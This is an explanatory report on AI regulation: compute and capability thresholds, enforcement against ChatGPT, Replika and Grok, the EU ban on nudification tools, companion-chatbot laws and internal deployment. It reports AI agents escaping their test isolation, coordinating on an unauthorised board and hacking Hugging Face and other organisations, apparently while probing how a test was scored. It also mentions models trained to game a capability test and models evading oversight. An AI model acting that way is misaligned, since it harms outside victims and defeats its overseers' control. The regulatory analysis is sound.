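Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, uses capability directly. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs several agencies to develop a classified way of measuring AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes the decision after consulting other officials. The order gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August.

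The test concerns only hacking, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at finding software flaws would not qualify. The order does not mention the number of users, the developer's revenue or the amount of training compute. A 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, used 10^26 training operations as one of its thresholds, so the federal government has moved from measuring the size of the training run to measuring what the model can do.

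Keeping the test secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to score badly on it. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether the level is sensible or whether officials apply it equally to different companies. Developers have no published number they can use to predict whether their next model will qualify, but the order lets them ask the government about a model still under development.

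The order makes participation voluntary for developers and rules out its use as authority for mandatory licensing. A company can therefore choose not to ask whether its model passes the threshold.

### Four invented systems under every test

The systems in this table are invented. Each has a different developer, which trained its own model and operates in the EU, the United States and China.

| | Free chatbot | Cyber model | Open-weight model | Internal model |
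| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who uses it | 60 million people a month in the EU, all of whom use its web search | 50 vetted organisations, some in the EU | Anyone who downloads it | The developer's staff |
| Training operations | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 10^27 |
| Developer's yearly revenue | $200 million | $10 billion | $100 million | $10 billion |
| **EU AI Act**, general-purpose model placed on the market | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on what staff use it for |
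| **EU AI Act**, systemic risk: over 10^25 operations, or a Commission decision | Only by decision | Presumed | Presumed | Presumed, if it counts as placed on the market |
| **Digital Services Act**: 45 million monthly EU users | Yes | No | No | No |
| **California, New York, Illinois**, frontier developer: over 10^26 operations | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| **California, New York, Illinois**, large frontier developer: also over $500 million revenue | No | Yes | No | Yes |
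| **California AI Transparency Act**: over 1 million monthly users, open to the public | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| **Executive Order 14409**: classified cyber threshold, voluntary | Very unlikely | Probably, if the developer asks | Depends on its cyber ability | Depends on its cyber ability |
| **China's Interim Measures**: offered to the public | Yes | Probably not | Unclear for the weights alone | No |

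The free chatbot and the cyber model have almost opposite results. The chatbot falls under the laws about public services, but its developer has no duties under the three states' frontier laws. The cyber model's developer has the heaviest state duties despite having only 50 customers. Most of the cyber model's answers in the table would stay the same if its developer expanded access to 20,000 vetted organisations. But if enough of the new customers were businesses in the EU, the Commission could cite the model's reach as another reason to regulate it.

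If the chatbot's developer removed web search, the Commission's reasoning about ChatGPT would no longer apply, and 60 million users might not be enough to trigger the DSA's strictest duties. The Commission could still designate the underlying model under the AI Act because of its impact, but it would have to make a case for doing so, since reaching 60 million users doesn't trigger designation automatically.

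The open-weight model was trained with more than 10^25 operations but fewer than 10^26, so the EU presumes that it poses systemic risk, while California, New York and Illinois do not treat it as a frontier model. If its developer slightly more than doubled the training run, the three states' laws would cover it, but only with the lighter duties, because the developer earns too little to count as large. It is unclear whether California's AI Transparency Act applies, because the developer cannot count the people who run downloaded copies. A company that used the weights to run a popular public chatbot would itself be subject to the user-based laws.

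The state laws apply to the internal model from the start of training. Whether the EU's AI Act applies is less certain. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists the conditions under which a purely internal model is exempt, including that it poses no systemic risk. A model trained with 10^27 operations would have trouble meeting that condition.

Critics of computing thresholds worry most about dangerous models that fall below them. Suppose the cyber model's developer distils it into a small model that keeps most of the hacking ability and takes 5 × 10^24 operations to train. The small model is below both the EU and the state computing thresholds. New York's original law might have covered it if the computing cost more than $5 million, but the amended law does not. The Commission could designate it after the fact, and the federal test might detect the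 ability if the developer volunteered it for testing.

### The dispute over computing thresholds

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains why lawmakers chose training compute and why he thinks it is becoming a less useful measure. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. For several years, researchers could predict roughly how much a model's performance on its training task would improve with more data and computing power, and those improvements tended to come with more useful abilities. A regulator who knew the size of a training run could therefore guess how capable the model would be. Very large runs also needed scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, which made the companies running them easy to find.

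Caputo wrote in January 2025, after reports that the leading developers were disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs. One explanation was a shortage of text. He cites an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of text, and suggests that leading models had already used around 15 trillion. Reasoning models were improving without larger pretraining runs, so a threshold based on training could miss some of the most capable models. Caputo acknowledges that experts disagreed about whether pretraining had slowed.

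The EU's 10^25 threshold is legally only a presumption, and the Commission can designate a smaller model. But Caputo expects regulators to rely mostly on the number in practice, because they have limited staff and can use it to decide where to look. He thinks this is especially likely if many more companies become able to build strong models and officials can no longer just track a few famous ones. He also objects to the AI Act's focus on models, because systems and agents built around them may become the larger source of risk.

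Defenders can answer part of this criticism by citing the laws' text. All three state laws count the computing used for fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason. Moving effort from pretraining to these later stages therefore does not remove it from the total. The EU's preamble also counts fine-tuning and synthetic data. But the laws leave out the computing that reasoning models use while answering.

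The other main defence, which *Training Compute Thresholds* made in 2024, is that the threshold works only as a first filter. This defence fits the EU's rules better than the states'. In the EU, a provider whose model is above 10^25 operations can argue that it is harmless, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below that threshold. The state definitions allow neither, so all three frontier laws exclude a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however dangerous it is, and cover one trained with 1.1 × 10^26, even if its capabilities are modest.

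Both systems allow for updates, but neither updates automatically. The Commission must change the 10^25 threshold, or supplement it with benchmarks, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The legislature stated in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further laws.

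If the nine-month halving in computing needs seen in image classification applied to frontier models, which nobody has shown, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two and a half years. Unless the threshold had been lowered by then, a developer could reproduce today's strongest covered models without becoming a frontier developer in any of the three states. Lowering the threshold would cover these copies, but it would also cover more companies, including many whose models were no longer unusual.

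When the department proposes a new definition, SB 53 requires it to consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment if the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the result. Training compute does fairly well on all of these, despite arguments about which operations to include, which explains why laws still use it after so much criticism.

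The alternatives meet those criteria less well. Revenue is easy to check but gives no information about the model. User numbers are available too late to meet the first criterion. Capability is closest to what worries lawmakers, but a developer can't know it for certain before training. Executive Order 14409 also shows how hard it is to make a capability test both public and difficult to game.

Caputo would monitor more inputs, including data, computing used to answer requests, and new algorithms, and would require more transparency. This could catch some models that a training-compute threshold misses, but it would mean measuring things that are harder to define and that companies regard as trade secrets. A simpler improvement would be for the states to copy the EU's power to designate a model below the threshold. Regulators could then deal with a distilled hacking model without lowering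 the threshold for everyone, if they found out about it in time.

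## How are mass-market chatbots and image tools policed?

Regulators have mostly acted against popular AI tools under general laws that predate the tools or cover much more than AI. Data protection law covers the personal information a chatbot learns from and collects. Consumer law covers how companies sell chatbots, online safety law covers the content people share, and criminal law applies to people who make illegal images. These laws apply regardless of how much computation was used to train a model.

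General law applies from the day a product launches, but lawmakers wrote it with other businesses in mind. Cases can therefore depend on which country's regulator is in charge or whether a chatbot is a type of service the law covers. Since 2025, legislators have also added narrower rules for companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, and for tools that make sexual images of real people.

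### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first European regulator to stop a major chatbot. ChatGPT suffered a data breach on 20 March 2023. Ten days later the Garante, acting under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took the service offline there. The Garante suspended the ban on 11 April and set conditions. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that OpenAI agreed to make its privacy policy easier to find and to give EU citizens a form to opt out of having their data used for training.

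A year and a half later, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online. The Garante found that OpenAI had failed to report the breach, had not identified a legal basis for training on personal data before it began training, had explained its practices poorly and had no system for checking users' ages. It also found that OpenAI had not run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023.

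OpenAI challenged the decision. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's civil court, first suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI guaranteed the full amount, then annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. The court's reasons concerned only the Garante's authority to decide the case.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that handles data across several EU countries answers mainly to the authority in the country of its main EU office. OpenAI had no EU office when it launched ChatGPT. It set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and the Irish authority formally recognised that office on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante notified OpenAI of its charges. The Garante issued the fine that November.

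The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that were complete before February 2024, and that it had sent Ireland its files on the continuing ones. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, the body of national data authorities, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision already exists. The court also thought the Garante's distinction would force a judge to decide what kind of breach had occurred before knowing who was allowed to investigate it, which would reverse the proper order.

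The court therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, as legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga point out in an analysis quoted by PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. OpenAI no longer has to pay, but it has no ruling that its training was lawful. Judging by the dates, a company can move a case to another member state by opening an office there, even after receiving the charges.

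The court noted that the GDPR lets any national authority concerned take provisional measures when it needs to act urgently, although it found no such urgency behind the fine. The Garante could probably still order a short block like the one in 2023, but the lead authority would normally decide on a lasting penalty.

### Replika

The Garante acted against Replika, a much smaller chatbot, before it acted against ChatGPT. Replika, made by the US company Luka, is a companion that users can talk to as a friend or romantic partner. In February 2023 the Garante ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, mainly because the app did not check ages and gave children unsuitable replies. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million under the GDPR for lacking a valid legal basis for processing data, an adequate privacy policy and effective age checks. It also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka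 trained the model.

The Rome judgment annulled only the decision against OpenAI and did not affect Luka's fine over Replika. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record in its subtitle as "One Fine, Zero Survivors", but that count omits the Replika fine. Luka could use OpenAI's argument only if it had an EU office before the Garante decided its case.

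The Garante has also warned users of services that can imitate a real person's voice or image, naming Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff as examples (Garante Privacy, 2026). A user who uploads somebody else's photograph is handling that person's data too.

### Grok in the European Union

Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, makes the chatbot Grok. People can use it in its own app or on Musk's social network X, where it can reply publicly to posts. According to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*, a surge of sexualised images began on 31 December 2025, after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Users then asked Grok to undress real women and children in photographs, and X did not restrict the feature until 8 January.

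The Decoder reports an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or about 200,000 a day. For images of children, sources disagree about what the estimate covers. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts child sexual abuse material at no less than 23,000 images. El Español's *Bruselas lanza otro expediente sancionador contra X por las imágenes sexualizadas* (2026) gives the same number for sexualised pictures of minors, a wider category in many legal systems.

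The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January 2026 under the DSA, which requires X, as a very large online platform, to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of its service. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of illegal content and gender-based violence, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk report before adding Grok features that could critically change X's risks. The maximum fine is 6% of turnover. X had already limited Grok's image feature by then, but a Commission spokesman quoted by El Español said that limiting the images was not enough and they had to disappear completely.

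The Commission had not reached a decision by early December 2026. X's €120 million fine of December 2025 came from a separate case about its paid verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data. Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026) reports that in July the Commission accepted X's remedies for those breaches.

Vergnolle thinks the Grok case should be easy, since few people dispute that sexual images of children are illegal. X has published three annual risk reports under the DSA. None covers Grok, and in one of them X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X or a "related system" that X had to assess. If the Commission accepts this, platforms could no longer leave an AI feature out of their risk reports by treating it as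 somebody else's product.

X could reply that a separate company developed Grok and that the DSA regulates platforms, so the question is worth settling formally. That reply is weakest for the version of Grok that posts images directly into X's feed. Vergnolle also cites an outside estimate of 83.5 million monthly users at the end of 2025, and press reports of internal documents showing that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of that year.

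### Grok in Britain and elsewhere

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, moved faster at first. It contacted X on 5 January 2026, gave the company four days to explain itself, and opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) sets out the duties at issue, which include assessing risks before a significant change to the service, preventing people from seeing intimate images shared without consent, and removing illegal content quickly. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can also ask a court to order internet providers to block a site.

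Nine months later, in October 2026, Ofcom had made no finding. It announced that it had gathered its evidence and would now decide whether X had broken the law. If it thinks so, it must send X a provisional decision and give the company a chance to respond before making a final one.

The investigation covers X, but Ofcom could not extend it to images people made in the separate Grok app. Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) explains that the Act leaves out a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot itself, it doesn't search several websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. The Act covers AI images shared on a social network like any other user post, so the same image can fall under different duties depending on which tool produced it.

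Ofcom still negotiated changes to the separate app, without a fine or a ruling. SpaceXAI blocked people from using it to make images of real people in revealing clothes such as bikinis. It later stopped people with UK internet addresses from making or viewing pornography with the image tool, and barred companion characters such as "Ani" from sexually explicit conversations with UK users. Ofcom says it will monitor these restrictions. Monitoring matters because *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) notes that Reuters had found Grok still making sexualised images of people even when the user said those people had not consented.

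Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok without waiting for an investigation. Indonesia acted on 10 January 2026 under its rules for operators of online systems, and Malaysia followed a day later under its communications law. The Philippines also blocked it briefly. All three restored access within weeks, after the company promised safeguards. A block puts immediate pressure on a company, but it also cuts off lawful users, and these governments published no findings comparable to those the Commission and Ofcom are preparing.

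Criminal and data protection authorities in Europe have opened their own inquiries. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a *Le Monde* report that Vergnolle cites. Ireland's data protection authority, which leads GDPR supervision of X under the EU's one-stop-shop system, opened an inquiry in February 2026.

In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI in January 2026 and sent the company a cease-and-desist letter. The main federal statute on nonconsensual intimate images, the Take It Down Act of 2025, makes it a crime to publish them, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Because the Act deals with publication, it largely does not cover tools that produce an image on a user's own screen.

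### The EU ban on intimate-image tools

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, added bans on two kinds of AI system to the AI Act, and both have applied since 2 December 2026. The first covers systems that make or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The second covers systems that make child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

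Almost any good image generator could produce such material if its developer removed the safeguards, so the ability alone does not make a system illegal. A company may not put the system on the EU market in either of two situations:

1. **Intended purpose.** The system exists to make the prohibited material.
2. **Foreseeable output without adequate safeguards.** Users could predictably and repeatedly get such material from the system as it was designed and trained, without major technical changes, and the provider has not built in safeguards that are reasonable and adequate for preventing this reliably and correcting misuse.

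Under the Regulation's preamble, adequate safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, taking into account foreseeable attempts to get around them. Examples include cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters and systems for reporting abuse. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) infers that a provider relying only on terms of use that forbid the practice would struggle to meet this standard.

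Clothoff, the app in the Garante's warning, exists to turn photographs of clothed people into nude images. That purpose puts it under the first test, so strong filters would not exempt it. Its best defence would be consent. Under the preamble, a tool intended for intimate images should include a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person shown. A box where the uploader ticks "I have permission" would probably not be enough, since the uploader is usually the person the ban is aimed at. An app that verified the adult in the picture and recorded their agreement might pass.

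Grok makes pictures of every kind, so the second test applies. Its behaviour in January 2026 would have easily met the first half of that test, because ordinary users repeatedly got the results with short text requests. Whether its safeguards were reasonable and adequate would have been harder to decide, but X's delay of more than a week in restricting the feature would have counted against it. The ban did not apply then, so regulators would have to judge what Grok does from December onwards. SpaceXAI would have a good defence if users now needed an elaborate trick to produce a nude image and the company fixed the weakness once someone reported it, but not if a plain request still worked.

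Many of the January pictures would fall outside the ban. The preamble limits it to exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, and excludes realistic pictures of partial nudity that show neither. The ban would therefore usually not cover a picture that puts a real woman in a bikini against her will, although the DSA, data protection law or national criminal law might still apply. Ofcom's informal arrangement with SpaceXAI is stricter on this point than the EU statute.

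A business that uses an AI system breaks the ban only if its purpose is to make the prohibited material. William Fry notes that the AI Act's duties for users do not cover private people acting for purely personal reasons. A teenager who uses an AI tool to undress a classmate in a photograph therefore falls under national criminal law, while the company that supplied the tool answers to the AI regulators.

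### Whether the ban was needed

The case for the ban is that no earlier EU law dealt with these tools directly. Euronews (2026) quotes Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, as saying that people saw a gap in the law on deepfakes and a chance to fill it. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* explains that the DSA covers Grok as part of X but may not cover a separate undressing app.

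Vergnolle doubts that adding new provisions is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones. She argues that Grok lacked guardrails because the company removed them or never built them, and that a weak result in this case would undermine the DSA on harder subjects such as disinformation. Her argument is strong for Grok on X, which the DSA already covered, although there is still no decision in the case. It is weaker for Clothoff, because the DSA's duty to assess platform risks gives regulators little to use against a company that isn't a platform.

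However, the fines could deter a company like SpaceXAI more than the dedicated undressing apps that made the ban seem necessary. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €700 million. An undressing app with €2 million in turnover could be fined at most €140,000, and its owner may be hard to find or live outside the EU. The Commission has already asked the big app stores, Google Search and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps off their services.

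National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office split enforcement of the EU ban on AI "nudification" apps, and people can complain to them or go directly to court, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. The AI Office is probably solely responsible for Grok on X, because it has exclusive authority over most AI systems inside very large platforms. In June, a national communications regulator told Tech Policy Press that officials had not fully settled how to divide the work (*EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*). The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

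### Companion chatbots in the United States

US action on companion chatbots began with lawsuits and requests for information. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son took his own life following long conversations with one of its characters. The company and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case will not produce a judgment on whether a chatbot company is liable for what its characters write. The same month, Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies under state consumer protection law, arguing that it had marketed a dangerous product to children.

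In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and limit companion chatbots used by children. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The orders carried no penalty, but the companies' answers could support later cases.

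New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, and California's SB 243 on 1 January 2026. China has had rules on human-like AI services since July 2026. The table's details for China come from the draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025.

| | New York | California | China (draft) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systems covered | AI that simulates a sustained human-like relationship, remembers earlier talks and asks unprompted emotional questions | AI that gives human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs over several conversations | Public services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users |
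| Reminders | That the user is not talking to a person, at the start and every three hours | That the chatbot is AI, if a reasonable person could be misled | That the chatbot is AI, and to take a break after two hours of continuous use |
| Risk of suicide | A protocol for detecting it and referring users to crisis services | A published protocol with referral to crisis services | A human takes over the conversation and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
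| Extra rules for minors | None | Break reminders every three hours; measures against sexual images | A special mode for minors; a guardian's consent for emotional companionship |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Government regulators |

It is unclear whether the American definitions cover general chatbots. New York's depends on what a system is designed to simulate, which suggests it covers Replika and Character.AI. California's depends on what a system is capable of, so a general assistant that remembers a lonely user and talks warmly to them every evening might count, even if its maker sells it for office work. Both laws exclude customer service bots. A provider that is unsure could treat its chatbot as covered, since notices and a crisis protocol cost little compared with a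 lawsuit.

California's rules for minors apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to ask. Another California law, AB 1043, addresses part of this problem. As enacted, it requires operating systems to collect users' ages from 1 January 2027 and to give apps an age bracket on request. A developer that receives the bracket then counts as knowing the user's age range. Since the age comes from whoever sets up the device, a child using a parent's old phone may still appear to be an adult.

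In October 2025, on the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a much stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom objected that the restriction was so broad it might amount to banning minors from using these products. Supporters thought companies should have to show that a product is safe before children use it. The two positions differ on who bears the risk while the evidence is incomplete. SB 243 lets a company release a chatbot without first showing that it is safe, and holds the company responsible if injuries follow.

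### China and the EU on human-like chatbots

China's draft would regulate conversations more closely. It would bar providers from encouraging suicide or manipulating users emotionally, and would require them to watch for signs of dependence and respond. This reduces privacy because providers can't detect dependence without analysing intimate conversations, and a human who takes over a chat has to read it. The New York and California laws also encourage companies to analyse conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts, but they call for a referral, not human intervention.

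The draft would also require a provider to carry out a security assessment once its service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. A companion app below both thresholds would avoid the assessment but would still have to remind users to take breaks and obtain consent for children.

The EU has no law specifically for companion apps, but its disclosure rule covers far more products. Since 2 August 2026, interactive AI systems have had to tell people they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Companies must also label deepfakes and put machine-readable marks on AI-made content, though systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to add the marks. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 3% of turnover. The rules do not require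 a chatbot to suggest a break or respond to a user in crisis, so a companion app could satisfy the disclosure rule and still encourage dependence. To stop it, a regulator would have to use general law, as the Garante did with Replika.

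## Which rules reach a model that has not been released to the public?

The laws on chatbots and image tools mostly protect people outside the company that makes them. But a developer can train a frontier model and let only its own staff use it, for a few months or permanently. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release.

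California's SB 53 expressly covers internal use. Lawyers dispute how far the EU AI Act covers internal use, and the US federal government relies on voluntary promises. These differences mattered in 2026, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of other organisations.

### Why duties usually start at release

The AI Act builds on EU product safety law, which covers goods such as toys and machinery. A toy maker can build unsafe prototypes in its workshop. Its duties begin when it supplies the toy to others, because the toy could then hurt a child, and an inspector could buy one and test it. Starting these duties at release also leaves researchers free to experiment. A developer often can't tell whether a model is dangerous until after building and testing it.

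Companies use unreleased frontier models to write code, review security and help develop other models. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports a common view among AI researchers that the most capable models at any given time are often the internal ones. He summarises the main worry about them as the possibility that AI systems will do more and more of the work of designing and training their successors, and that their abilities could then grow too quickly for people to understand or control. This could happen without any release.

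### What counts as placing on the market

A developer can place a model on the market without a public launch or payment, as long as it supplies the model in the course of a commercial activity. *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the law firm Freshfields' summary of the European Commission's guidelines, lists several ways to do this, including copying the model onto a customer's infrastructure. A developer that supplied a restricted model to a single vetted bank in Frankfurt would therefore normally have placed it on the market.

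The list also includes models that no outsider can use, if the developer uses them for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others or that affect people's rights in the Union. A model that screened applicants for jobs at the developer's Dublin office would probably be included because it would affect the applicants' rights.

Other internal uses are harder to classify because the Act treats systems and models differently. Article 2, as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, covers providers that place AI systems on the market *or put them into service*. For general-purpose models, it refers only to placing them on the market. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use in the Union. If a company gives its Dublin engineers an internal coding agent, it has arguably put a system into service, but it is not clear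 that it has placed the underlying model on the market.

Recital 97, in the EU AI Act's preamble, says that a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 97*). The recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but it adds that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

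### Where lawyers disagree

Pistillo thinks the Act reaches most of the models that frontier companies use internally. A model needs an interface, tools and permissions to do much useful work, and adding these makes it part of a system. Once the company puts that system into service, Recital 97 applies. The European Commission's exemption for internal models supports his view, because its conditions exclude systemic-risk models.

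Opponents can point to Article 2, where lawmakers used "putting into service" for systems but not for models. A recital can help interpret an article but can't override it. Pistillo himself uses this principle against Recital 109, which seems to exempt any model used for scientific research. He could answer that Recital 97 only explains what "placing on the market" means. He also points out that, under the opposing interpretation, the Act would cover a company's weaker internal systems but not those built on its most powerful models, which would be strange.

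Another problem is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping *before* they are placed on the market. A company could argue that this exclusion covers a model used only to design its successor. The model would then not legally be a general-purpose model, and so could not be a systemic-risk model. Pistillo's interpretation implies that using the model in an internal system already places it on the market. The disagreement therefore depends on when a model reaches the market. The European Commission's guidelines do not settle this because, as the Commission acknowledges, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

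### The research exemptions

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model or system before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) concerns research done with a model, and exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.

The Act does not define scientific research, but its preamble contrasts it with "product-oriented" research. Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, for the distinction. Under REACH, scientific research means experiments under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while scaling up production in a pilot plant is product-oriented. By analogy, a model that researchers deliberately train to deceive, so that they can study deception, would be scientific. A model that works out how to use the company's chips more efficiently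 would be product-oriented, so the Act would still cover it.

Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. Some pure science is done on a very large scale. The paper announcing the Higgs boson, based on work at the Large Hadron Collider, had around 3,000 authors. The preamble to the GDPR also counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific research, which would help a company claim a wide exemption. A purpose test is also difficult to apply, because a training method discovered in basic research may later be used to build a commercial model.

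In this example, an invented American company trains a model with 10^27 operations and never offers it to customers.

| Internal use | Argument that the AI Act applies | Argument that it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running a customer service sold in the EU | The model is essential to a service for others | Weak |
| Screening applicants for its Dublin office | The model affects people's rights in the Union | Weak |
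| Helping Dublin engineers design the next model | The company has put a system into service in the Union, and the research is for a product | The model is still in research and development, before any release |
| Helping engineers in California design the next model | Staff in the EU may use the results | The company has supplied nothing in the Union |
| Studying deception in a deliberately flawed copy | Weak | Its sole purpose is scientific research |

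The fourth use is probably the most important for AI safety, but it is uncertain whether the Act covers it. Article 2 also covers foreign providers of AI systems if people use the system's output in the Union. Pistillo gives the example of a company that runs an internal system abroad and shares the system's research with its European staff. If all its staff were in California, the company would have a stronger argument that the Act did not apply until the company released the next model in Europe.

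### How far the Code of Practice reaches before release

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models with systemic risk and applies well before release. In the passages Pistillo quotes, signatories must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, including during development, and may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if they find its risks acceptable. Freshfields reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with its first large pretraining run.

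Signatories must also report to the AI Office how they have used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and outline how they intend to develop it further over the next six months. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk, so signatories must consider that ability for the models the Code covers.

But a voluntary code can't extend the Act to models that the Act leaves out. Pistillo warns against confusing early duties for a covered model with coverage of a model that is never released. For example, while OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, the Code gave it reasons to assess the model before launch. If OpenAI kept using the model internally after cancelling the launch, whether those duties continued would depend on which interpretation of the Act is right.

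### What the US states require for internal use

SB 53 avoids most of this uncertainty because it explicitly covers internal use. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including risk from their own use of their models. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover the risk that a model gets around its developer's oversight and explain how the developer reviews its safety measures before using a model extensively internally.

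Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risk from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they give the office in writing. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

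These rules mainly require companies to plan and disclose. SB 53 does not require a company to get the state's permission before using a dangerous model internally. The company writes its own framework, and if it does not follow that framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.01% of a year's sales.

New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach to internal risk but has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than either by requiring independent audits, which will be annual and begin in 2028, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. California requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but does not require an audit. Connecticut's narrower approach focuses on internal channels for reporting risks and on protecting whistleblowers. Employees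 may be the only people who know about a problem with an unreleased model, so whistleblower rules could matter more for these models than for a public chatbot.

### The 2026 testing incidents

Attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that a large group of its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack, and began to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

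The agents had been taking a test of their hacking ability and were supposed to be isolated from each other. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

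Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations, some as early as April, during tests it had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September.

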